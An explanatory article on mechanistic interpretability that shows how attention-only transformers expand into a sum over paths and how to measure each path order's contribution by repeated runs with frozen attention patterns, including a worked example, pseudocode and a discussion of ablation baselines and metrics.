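# Truncating the attention-only transformer expansion by path order

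## Attention-only transformers written as a sum over paths

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Most transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs. Researchers train such models mostly to study them, since their arithmetic is simple enough to write out in full. If the attention patterns (which positions draw on which) stay fixed, the whole model becomes a sum of terms, one for every path along which information can travel from an input token to the prediction. Researchers can truncate this sum by keeping the terms for short paths and dropping those for long ones, then check how much of the model's behaviour remains.

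The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a network's weights to work out what it computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) used it to analyze models with at most two attention layers. A raw weight matrix is hard to interpret because its rows and columns correspond to unnamed directions inside the network. A term for a complete path starts and ends at tokens, so a reader can interpret at least its two ends.

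### From tokens to a loss

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The embedding, a matrix $W_E$, assigns each token a vector. These vectors start the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$, converts the vector at each position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

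Cross-entropy loss measures how good those probabilities are. For a single prediction it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a body of text is the average over its tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. If it gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that prediction would be about 0.69 nats.

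The algebra below omits two parts of real models, biases and layer normalization. Biases, the constants that a layer adds, mostly become constants added to the logits. Layer normalization is harder to handle. It rescales each vector before the vector enters a layer, and Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights except for a scaling factor that differs from vector to vector. The expansion is exact only if that factor is also treated as fixed.

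### What one attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. A head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value, takes a weighted average of the values, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$. At position $i$ the output is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j .$$

With $W_{OV}=W_O W_V$, the same thing for all positions at once is

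$$h(x)=(A\otimes W_{OV})\,x .$$

The matrix to the left of $\otimes$ mixes positions, and the matrix to its right acts on each vector separately.

The left factor $A$ is the attention pattern. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Each row sums to one, and entries for later positions are zero, because a model that predicts the next token must not see that token. The right factor $W_{OV}$ determines what the head reads from the position it attends to and what it writes to the residual stream at the destination. This matrix has low rank. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head works with 64, so the rank of $W_{OV}$ is at most 64.

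The head computes its attention pattern from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of a query $W_Q x_i$ at the destination with a key $W_K x_j$ at each possible source, then applies a softmax to each row of the resulting scores. A head therefore has two separable halves: the QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it moves. From token to logit, the OV circuit is the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which has a row and a column for every vocabulary entry.

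### Why frozen patterns make the logits linear

In an ordinary run, a head uses $x$ both to compute the attention pattern $A$, through a softmax, and as the input that $A$ averages. The head is therefore a nonlinear function of $x$. Elhage and colleagues avoid this nonlinearity with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each $A$ is constant, and the model's other operations are additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. The logits of that run are therefore a linear function of the tokens, represented as one-hot vectors.

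On the original text, the second run reproduces the first exactly, so freezing the attention patterns loses no accuracy. But the linear function describes only how the model handled that text. If one word of the input changed, an ordinary run would produce new attention patterns, while the frozen model would keep the old ones. Each new text therefore requires its own recording of the patterns.

### Multiplying out the layers

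A model with no layers at all just embeds each token and unembeds it again:

$$T=\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E ,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, which here means that nothing moves between positions. An attention layer takes the stream $x$ and returns $x$ plus the outputs of its heads, so in the formula it is a factor of the form $\mathrm{Id}+\sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h$. Two layers give two such factors, the later one on the left:

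$$T=(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h_2}A^{h_2}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{h_1}A^{h_1}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E).$$

What remains is school algebra. One multiplies out the brackets, using the rule $(A\otimes W)(B\otimes V)=AB\otimes WV$, and gets

$$T=\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_{h}A^{h}\otimes W_UW_{OV}^{h}W_E+\sum_{h_2,h_1}A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E .$$

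The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last sum runs over all pairs of one second-layer head and one first-layer head. Expanding the product, which has one factor per layer, gives one term for each path. At each layer, a path either skips the layer or passes through one of its heads.

The direct path $W_UW_E$ depends only on the current token, so it can represent at most bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. In a model with attention heads, other terms account for some of these statistics, and the direct path tends to represent the rest. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama", which general rules of grammar would not predict.

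In a single-head term, the head attends from the present token to one earlier token, the source, and its OV circuit converts the source token into a change in the logits. Very often the head copies, meaning that the source token raises its own probability. Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, judging by the eigenvalues of the heads' OV circuits, a test they consider imperfect. They call the resulting statistics skip-trigrams because they involve only three tokens (the source, the present token and the predicted token).

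A head that uses an earlier "keep" to predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" also wrongly makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the head's term is split into two circuits. The QK circuit depends on the source and present tokens, the OV circuit depends on the source and predicted tokens, and neither depends on all three.

A two-head term moves what another head has already moved. In layer 1, head $h_1$ brings information from position $j$ to position $m$, and in layer 2, head $h_2$ carries it on from $m$ to $i$. The product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ adds up all the intermediate stops:

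$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij}=\sum_m A^{h_2}_{im}A^{h_1}_{mj}.$$

Suppose position 9 gives 0.7 of its attention in layer 2 to position 6, and position 6 gives half of its attention in layer 1 to position 2. The path through position 6 then contributes 0.35 to the link from 2 to 9. Each row of the product of the two heads' attention patterns sums to one, so the product is itself an attention pattern. The pair also has its own matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. It is called a virtual attention head because it appears as a head in the expansion but has no separate weights in the model. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If the first head finds the previous clause and the second finds the subject of a clause, the virtual head would give something like "the subject of the previous clause".

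The order of a path is the number of attention heads it passes through by way of their values. The direct path has order 0, single-head terms have order 1, and virtual attention heads have order 2 or more. Order does not depend on which layers the heads are in, so a single-head term has order 1 whether its head is in the first layer or the twelfth. Truncating at order $n$ keeps every term up to order $n$ and drops the rest.

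The terms add up to the logits, but the loss applies a softmax and a logarithm to that sum, so no term has a fixed share of the loss in nats. One can still compare the loss with and without a whole group of terms.

### Three ways for one head to use another

A later head computes its values, keys and queries from the residual stream, and an earlier head's output can contribute to any of the three. In V-composition, the earlier output contributes to the later head's values, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. In K-composition, it contributes to the keys, which changes which positions the later head attends to. In Q-composition, it contributes to the queries, which changes which keys they match.

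Only V-composition produces terms of order 2 and above. Q- and K-composition shape the attention patterns, which the expansion treats as constants, so the recorded patterns already include the effects of earlier heads. A second-layer head's attention pattern can therefore depend entirely on the first layer, and the path through that head alone is still order 1.

Freezing the attention patterns hides some of the terms in the expansion. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) treats each layer as a single block and leaves the second layer's patterns unfrozen. Two layers then give ten terms: three without composition, one each for Q-, K- and V-composition, and four that combine them. Taylor points out that the softmax does not strictly allow such a split. Freezing the patterns reduces the same layer-by-layer count to four: the direct path,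 each layer alone, and the second layer after the first.

### How many paths there are

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas derived the same expansion in *Attention is not all you need* in March 2021, nine months before the Anthropic paper by Elhage and colleagues. They were studying what attention can express, and used the sum over paths as a step in proving that a deep stack of attention layers, without MLPs or the skip connections that let information bypass a layer, drives the vectors at all positions towards the same vector. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this work as the most striking precedent for their mathematics, and claim applying it to reverse-engineer models as their own contribution.

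Dong and colleagues also have the neater bookkeeping. They treat "skip this layer" as one more head, number 0, whose attention pattern and weight matrix are both the identity. A path is then a choice among $H+1$ options at each of $L$ layers, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and there are $(H+1)^L$ paths in all. For a path of order $k$ one picks the $k$ layers it does not skip and then a head in each of them, which gives

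$$\binom{L}{k}H^k$$

paths. Without skip connections only the $H^L$ paths of full length would exist. Elhage and colleagues mention the same "identity head" as a possible simplification, but keep the residual stream separate because it behaves differently from real heads.

With 12 heads per layer the counts are as follows.

| Order | Two layers | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 144 |
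| 2 | 144 | 9,504 |
| 3 | none | 380,160 |
| 11 | none | about 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 12 | none | about 8.9 × 10¹² |
| All orders | 169 | 13¹², about 2.3 × 10¹³ |

The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of twelve heads, but it also has MLPs, and the table counts only paths through attention. In the twelve-layer model, orders 11 and 12 together account for about three quarters of the paths, while orders 0 to 3 account for roughly one in sixty million.

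The number of terms doesn't matter in an ordinary run of the model, which computes their sum by applying the layers one after another. It matters when someone wants to read the terms individually. A single OV circuit, written out over a vocabulary of 50,000, has 2.5 billion entries, and nobody is going to inspect twenty-three trillion products of such circuits. If orders 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the twelve-layer model's output, there would be 145 terms to understand. Stopping at order 2 would leave 9,649, which is still a lot, but few enough for a computer to rank and a person to sample. According to Taylor, the expansion is useful only if relatively few terms, preferably of low order, account for most of the output.

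The number of terms doesn't determine how much they matter, since a term can exist in the algebra and contribute almost nothing. When head $h_2$ reads from directions of the residual stream that $h_1$ hardly writes to, the product $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is close to zero. Taylor takes this as a reason for optimism, because heads that each use 64 of 768 dimensions have plenty of room to use separate subspaces in different layers. A footnote on the same page gives the counterargument that twelve heads of 64 dimensions add up to 768, so one layer's heads can together fill the whole stream, and a fair number of heads in the next layer must then read something they wrote. Elhage and colleagues also point out that virtual heads could be negligible individually and still matter in aggregate, and they suspect that these terms matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. Removing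 all the terms above a given order and measuring the loss would test this, and it takes only a handful of repeated runs, without listing the paths.

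## How to run a model truncated at a chosen order

Researchers often measure how much a component matters by replacing its output with zeros and seeing how much the loss rises. This method, called ablation, doesn't work directly on a virtual attention head, because no activation in the model holds its output alone. A second-layer head writes a single vector at each position, which mixes what the head moved from the original embeddings with what it moved from the first layer's outputs, so zeroing it deletes both. One could compute the expanded equation term by term, but Elhage and colleagues dismiss this as horribly slow and exponentially worse for deeper models. They instead run the ordinary model several times, each time adding the head outputs from the run before.

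### The algorithm

1. Run the model normally on a text. Save every head's attention pattern, and keep the logits for comparison later.
2. Run the model on the same text with the saved patterns in place of newly computed ones. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead of that output. Record the loss. Only the direct path reaches the logits, so this run is truncated at order 0.
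3. Run the model again with the same patterns. For each head, add the output saved in the previous run, and save the new output for the next run. Record the loss. This run is truncated at order 1.
4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition raises the order by one.

Elhage and colleagues count the recording run as step 1, so their step $n$ truncates at order $n-2$. Below, "run $k$" means the run truncated at order $k$, and the recording run has no number.

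The marginal loss reduction of order $k$ is the loss of run $k-1$ minus the loss of run $k$. Order 0 has no earlier run, so its reduction needs another baseline, such as the loss of a uniform guess. Subtracting the logits of run $k-1$ from those of run $k$ gives exactly the order-$k$ terms of the expansion.

Freezing the attention patterns restricts the truncation to V-composition. In run 0, a second-layer head reads a residual stream without the first layer's outputs. If it computed its attention pattern from that stream, it might attend to different positions than in the original model, and the experiment would mix the effect of the changed pattern with the effect of removing V-composition. Researchers still freeze attention patterns for similar reasons. Attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another, also use frozen patterns to make the interactions linear.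 These graphs appear in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which Elhage and colleagues published their paper.

### An example with two heads

This example uses a model with two layers and one head per layer, a one-token text, and vectors that are single numbers. The embedding is 1, head 1 multiplies its input by 0.5, head 2 multiplies its input by 0.4, and the unembedding changes nothing. Both attention patterns equal 1 because there is only one position to attend to. In an ordinary run, the residual stream starts at 1, rises to 1.5 after head 1, and ends at $1.5+0.4\times1.5=2.1$.

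The truncated runs go as follows.

| Run | Head 1 reads | Head 1's output, saved | Added for head 1 | Head 2 reads | Head 2's output, saved | Added for head 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Orders 0, 1 and 2 therefore contribute 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying out $(1+0.4)(1+0.5)$ gives the same numbers: 1 for the direct path, $0.5+0.4=0.9$ for the two single-head terms, and $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ for the virtual head.

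The truncation happens at head 2. In run 1, head 2 reads 1.5, because the stream already contains head 1's saved output, and produces 0.6. But the run instead adds 0.4, head 2's output from run 0, when it read only the embedding. The extra 0.2 enters the stream in run 2. Ordinary ablation can't remove this 0.2 because no activation in any run equals it.

If we added a third layer whose head multiplies by 0.2, runs 0 to 3 would end at 1, 2.1, 2.48 and 2.52. Run 2 would then fall short of the full output by 0.04, which is the contribution of the path through all three heads.

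### Why each run adds one order

The proof is a short induction. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the text, and let $F_h=A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h$ be head $h$ with its attention pattern frozen. Let $s_h^{(k)}$ be the output that run $k$ saves for head $h$, and set $s_h^{(-1)}=0$, since run 0 adds zeros. In run $k$, head $h$ reads the embeddings plus whatever the run has added for heads in earlier layers:

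$$s_h^{(k)}=F_h\Big(x_0+\sum_{g\ \text{before}\ h}s_g^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

The residual stream at the end of the run is

$$y^{(k)}=x_0+\sum_h s_h^{(k-1)}.$$

We want to prove that $s_h^{(k)}$ is the sum of all paths that end at head $h$ and have order at most $k+1$, counting $h$ itself.

For $k=0$ the sum over earlier heads is zero, so $s_h^{(0)}=F_hx_0$. This is the only path of order 1 that ends at $h$, so the claim holds.

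Now suppose it holds for run $k-1$. Because $F_h$ is linear,

$$s_h^{(k)}=F_hx_0+\sum_{g\ \text{before}\ h}F_h\,s_g^{(k-1)}.$$

By assumption, each $s_g^{(k-1)}$ contains every path of order at most $k$ that ends at $g$. Applying $F_h$ lengthens each path by one head, which gives the paths of order 2 to $k+1$ that end at $h$. Each of these paths appears exactly once, because it has exactly one head just before $h$. Together with $F_hx_0$, these are all the paths the claim requires.

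The final stream $y^{(k)}$ therefore consists of the direct path and every path of order 1 to $k$. Multiplying by $W_U$ gives the logits truncated at order $k$. Each head on a path sits in a later layer than the head before it, so no path in an $L$-layer model passes through more than $L$ heads. Run $L$ therefore includes every path and, with frozen patterns, reproduces the original output.

The repeated runs are a form of Jacobi iteration, an old numerical method for solving systems of equations that recomputes every unknown from the previous round's values. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (Song, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses it to compute all the layers of a network at once instead of one after another, treating the forward pass as a system of equations with one unknown per step. Each step depends only on earlier steps, so step 1 is correct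 after one round, step 2 after two, and all $T$ steps after at most $T$ rounds. The longest chain of dependencies sets the limit, which can be lower than $T$. Heads in the same layer don't depend on one another, so two layers of 12 heads need two rounds, rather than 24, to get every head's output correct, and one more run to add those outputs up.

Song and colleagues prove this for any functions and any starting values. Truncation by order also requires linear heads and a start from zero, because otherwise the intermediate runs are not sums of short paths.

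Song and colleagues' reason for stopping the iteration early also resembles the argument for truncating at a low order. In a DenseNet, a type of image network in which each layer reads the outputs of all earlier layers, the longest chain runs through every layer. They still estimated a speedup of about 2.1 times, because many of the learned connections are weak enough to ignore. An attention-only transformer has a similar layout, since every head reads a sum that includes all earlier heads' outputs. The losses of the runs can help show whether its connections are also weak.

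In a deep model, it isn't safe to stop just because the logits barely change from one run to the next. A virtual head can write to directions that a later head reads but the unembedding doesn't, so order 2 might contribute almost nothing to the logits and order 3 a good deal. It is safe to stop once no head's saved output changes at all between two runs, because further runs will change nothing either.

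### What it costs

The full procedure takes $L+2$ forward passes (the recording run and runs 0 to $L$). That is 4 passes for the two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, which has 169 paths, and 14 for the twelve-layer model, which has about 23 trillion. Stopping at order $n$ takes $n+2$ passes. Run $L$ only reproduces the original logits, so one can skip it once the code is known to work.

Dong and colleagues instead isolated individual paths in small trained models with six layers and two or three heads per layer. Even these models have 729 or 4,096 paths, and the experiment used random samples of paths of each length. Sampling can compare individual paths, while the repeated runs give only the total for each order. If order 2 mattered in the two-layer model, someone would still have to find out which of its 144 virtual heads were responsible.

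Memory can be a bigger constraint than time. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the two-layer model has about 100 million attention weights to store. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, storing each head's output separately adds another 38 million numbers. Unless individual heads need to be selected, saving the sum of each layer's head outputs works equally well, because only that sum is added to the stream. This reduces the 38 million numbers to about 3 million.

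### The algorithm in code

A hook is a function that runs at a chosen point in the forward pass and can read or replace the activation there. The algorithm needs one hook on the attention patterns and one on the head outputs:

```python
patterns, full_logits = run(model, tokens)   # ordinary run
saved = {h: zeros for h in heads}

for k in range(L + 1):                       # run k keeps orders 0 to k
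    new = {}

    def pattern_hook(pattern, h):
        return patterns[h]                   # frozen pattern

    def output_hook(output, h):
        new[h] = output.clone()              # save the new output
        return saved[h]                      # add the previous one

    logits[k] = run(model, tokens, pattern_hook, output_hook)
    loss[k] = cross_entropy(logits[k], next_tokens)
    saved = new

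for k in range(1, L + 1):
    reduction[k] = loss[k - 1] - loss[k]
```

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for interpretability, has hooks for both attention patterns and head outputs. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows how to list them. The first layer's attention patterns are at `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, and its head outputs are at `hook_result` in the same block if the option `use_attn_result` is on. The script *induction experiment* contains a suitable configuration, with two layers of 12 heads, no MLPs, no layer normalization and `use_attn_result` switched on. Untrained weights are enough to test the code, because the algebra holds for any weights.

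The complete procedure seems to have no public code or tutorial. Elhage and colleagues describe it in words, and the companion exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread cover writing head weights by hand. Their paper links to an informal video on term importance in two-layer models, but the series page, *Transformer Circuit Videos*, warns that the thinking is very rough and errors are very possible.

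### Keeping one layer's heads

Elhage and colleagues also divided the single-head terms of their two-layer model by layer. Isolating one layer's terms means repeating run 1 with the saved outputs for that layer's heads and zeros for all other heads. The result is the direct path plus that layer's single-head terms. In the two-head example, this result is 1.5 for layer 1 and 1.4 for layer 2. A full split at order 1 takes one extra run per layer.

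Truncating by path order is different from deleting a layer from the complete model. Deleting head 1 from the example, with attention patterns frozen, lowers the output from 2.1 to 1.4. The drop of 0.7 is the sum of head 1's own term, 0.5, and the term from the virtual head it forms with head 2, 0.2.

Above order 1, the result depends on which runs are restricted to the chosen heads. If every run adds zeros for the unwanted heads, the final output contains only paths whose heads are all chosen. For head 2 in the example, at order 2, this gives 1.4, which measures what layer 2 could do without layer 1's outputs in its values. If only the last run adds the zeros, the output contains the paths whose last head is chosen, whatever came before. This gives 1.6, which is how much layer 2 writes to the logits.

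### Checks on an implementation

The order-0 run must equal embedding times unembedding, $W_UW_E$, at every position, plus the contribution of any position vectors or biases that the model adds outside the heads. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained put position information only into the queries and keys, so their stream starts as the token embedding alone. Normalization complicates the comparison further, so it is best to test the code first on a model without it.

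The logits of the order-$L$ run must match those of the original run, up to rounding error. Comparing logits is better than comparing average loss, since errors on different tokens can cancel in an average.

Several easy mistakes show up when the code runs on the two-head example:

| Implementation | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The hook returns the new output instead of the saved one | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
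| The saved outputs never get updated and stay at zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The hook saves and replaces the whole residual stream after each layer | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The code calls `clone` to prevent one cause of the constant 1s. Without it, writing the old output into the block of memory that holds the newly saved output would overwrite the new output.

Forgetting to freeze the attention patterns is a worse mistake, because both checks still pass. Run 0 adds zeros for every head, so the patterns don't affect its logits. Run $L$ is correct because the result of Song and colleagues also holds for nonlinear functions, including heads that compute their own patterns. In a two-layer model, only run 1 is wrong. The second-layer outputs it adds come from run 0, where those heads computed their patterns without any input from the first layer. Run 2 corrects these outputs, so the effect of Q- and K-composition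 on the loss is counted as a contribution of order 2. This could lead someone to conclude that virtual heads matter a great deal in a model that hardly uses them. The two-head example doesn't expose the mistake either, because its text has one token and each head can attend only to that token.

To catch it, one can calculate run 1 without the repeated-run code. For each head, apply the recorded pattern and $W_{OV}$ to the embeddings, add up the results, add the embeddings themselves, and unembed:

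$$W_U\Big(x_0+\sum_h (A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h)\,x_0\Big).$$

The test text should have many tokens. With 24 heads, the calculation takes moments, and the result should match run 1 at every position.

A quicker test is to double the embeddings after recording the attention patterns. In a model without biases or normalization, this should exactly double the logits of every truncated run. The logits generally won't double if a head recomputes its pattern.

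## Choices that change how much each order appears to contribute

Two people can run the repeated-run algorithm correctly on the same model and measure different contributions from order 2 if they treat layer normalization differently, replace the dropped terms with something other than zeros, or score the result differently. Even with these choices fixed, the measured contribution of a group of terms depends on which other terms are already present.

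### Frozen or recomputed normalization scales

Layer normalization can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for the division of each vector by its standard deviation (the "scale" below). This division happens whenever a head reads the residual stream and again before the unembedding. A truncated stream contains fewer terms, so its scale differs from the full stream's. One can reuse the scales recorded in the ordinary run, as with the attention patterns, or recompute them from the truncated stream.

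Freezing the scales keeps the model linear, so subtracting one run's logits from the next still gives exactly the terms of one order. But a frozen scale depends on the terms the truncation dropped. Suppose the scale before the unembedding is 10 in the full model but 2 for the embeddings alone, and that before the division, the direct path puts the correct token's logit 4 above its only rival's. The frozen scale reduces this lead to 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51 nats. The recomputed scale reduces it to 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. If the full model's loss is 0.05, the attention heads get credit for 0.46 nats with the frozen scale and 0.08 with the recomputed one.

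Recomputing shows what the model would predict if the remaining terms were all it had. But dropping one term then changes the size of all the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head whose output goes straight to the final stream. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the head's removal, and $d$ is what the head contributed to the correct token's logit $\ell$, the logit changes by

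$$\Delta\ell=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,d .$$

If $\ell=10$ and $d=0.5$, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5 if the scale stayed the same. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, so a helpful head looks slightly harmful.

The scale usually shrinks when a head is removed. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the scale on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output reduced the scale on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text did so on 90.66%. Across several models, they estimate that the change in scale makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though they advise against treating this figure as precise.

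In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two options by calculating each GPT-2 Small head's effect on the correct token's logit, first with the recorded scale and then with a recomputed one. The two effects differed by about 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect. This figure comes from single heads in a model with MLPs. Truncation removes many head outputs at once, so the discrepancy could well be larger.

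Using a model without layer normalization also avoids the choice. Baroni and colleagues removed it from GPT-2 by replacing each scale with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. On filtered text from the Pile, a public dataset, the resulting models' losses were 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than those of the best comparison model. The discrepancy between the two calculations fell to zero. However, a truncation of such a model describes the fine-tuned model, whose internals only resemble the original's.

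Elhage and colleagues don't mention the normalization scales in their published recipe. Freezing the scales seems the better default, because otherwise "the contribution of order 2" doesn't refer to a fixed set of terms. Recomputing them is still worthwhile as a second measurement. Doubling the embeddings in run 0 shows which option the code uses. Apart from biases, the logits double if the final scale is frozen and stay the same if it is recomputed. Comparing run $L$ with the original logits doesn't distinguish the two options, because both reproduce those logits.

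### Zeros or averages in place of the dropped terms

Literal truncation replaces the dropped terms with zeros, a practice that researchers who ablate parts of ordinary models often distrust. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no inherent reason to treat zero as a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

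Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the text, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value itself. That value may make the model treat the text as a different one or behave in ways it never did in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, so most of the component's apparent importance when zeroed was spoofing. The best constant did 33.0% of the damage that averages did.

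That result doesn't carry over fully to truncation. In a model with frozen patterns and scales, an odd input can't make later heads attend to the wrong place, because they only multiply and add. The remaining objection to zeros is that they also remove constant effects. If the virtual attention heads raise the comma's logit by the same amount on every text, replacing their output with zeros removes that increase, so the measured contribution of order 2 includes an effect that a bias could produce.

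Using averages instead of zeros removes this credit and requires only one change to the algorithm. Run 0 adds each head's average output over a large body of text, with the same vector at every position. Each row of an attention pattern sums to one, so a later head turns a constant vector $m$ into $W_{OV}m$, which is also the same at every position. In a model without normalization, run $k$ contains all paths up to order $k$, plus one constant vector that replaces all the longer paths. Run $L$ still reproduces the original logits.

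Replacing the long paths' output with zeros is the right way to test whether one can delete those paths from the equation. Replacing it with its average is better for measuring how much the output depends on the particular text, and for runs with recomputed scales, because zeros disturb the scale most. One could also fit the best constant for each order, as Li and Janson do for components, but the loss should then be measured on text not used for fitting.

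### Loss, KL divergence, logits or top tokens

Loss is the natural measure of prediction quality because training minimizes it, but it is a weaker measure of whether the truncated model behaves like the full one. Two models can have the same average loss while doing well on different tokens, and a truncated model can have lower loss than the full model if the dropped terms were harmful. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this problem in studies that replace individual activations. Some heads consistently make predictions worse, so an analysis that finds half the helpful heads and leaves out all the harmful ones can seem to explain all of the model's performance.

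The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the truncated model with the full model instead of with the text. If the full model gives token $t$ probability $p(t)$ and the truncated model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)} ,$$

averaged over positions and measured in nats. It is zero only when the two distributions match, so a truncation gets no reward for removing the full model's mistakes. On the other hand, it also counts differences that may not matter to the person doing the analysis.

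Logit error, such as the average squared difference between the two models' logits, measures the size of the missing terms before the softmax distorts it. It is best computed after subtracting each model's mean logit, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logit error also gives equal weight to all 50,000 tokens, most of which have almost no chance of coming next. The difference between the correct token's logit and a chosen alternative's is a more focused measure, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. It can also mislead, because general damage to the model may lower the alternative's logit and so increase the difference.

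Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. It is easy to explain, but it changes only when a different token moves into first place. If order 1 brings the correct token from 500th place to second and order 2 lifts it into first, the metric attributes the whole improvement to order 2. Probabilities have a similar problem. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

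The choice of metric affects which components look important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for known heads in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of two-person sentence. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they detected both of the heads known to work against the correct answer using either logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability.

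KL divergence best measures how well the short paths kept after truncation reproduce the model, while loss allows comparison with earlier work. Both need only the logits that the runs already produce, so there is little reason to report only one.

### Average loss or loss on chosen tokens

A small average effect can come from a large effect on a few tokens. If order 2 lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred and has no effect on the rest, its average reduction is 0.02 nats. Rushing and Nanda found that heads tend to have significant direct effects on only a small share of tokens. Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel in the average, so a histogram of the loss change per token is more informative than the mean alone.

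The same model can appear to rely on different orders depending on the text. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, to test its induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the first copy, no model can predict the next token better than chance. In later copies, the direct path barely helps, because the tokens don't follow the bigram statistics of real text, so nearly all the improvement must come from attention. The direct path contributes much more in ordinary prose.

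Scoring chosen tokens makes sense if the question concerns a particular behaviour, but the rule for choosing them should be set before the measurement. Picking the tokens on which order 2 helped most, and then reporting that it helped a lot on them, would prove little.

### Why the order of adding matters

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the direct path gives them equal logits. Order 1 gives the correct token a lead of 3 logits, and order 2 adds 1 more. With a lead of $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

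| Terms added to the direct path | Lead of the correct token | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 |
| Order 1 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.018 |

In the usual sequence, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049 and then to 0.018. Order 1 reduces it by 0.64 nats and order 2 by 0.03, a ratio of about 21 to 1, although order 1 adds only three times as many logits. In the same model, order 2 would reduce the loss by 0.38 nats, more than twelve times as much, if it were added first. This happens because little loss remains for later terms to remove once order 1 has made the correct token very likely.

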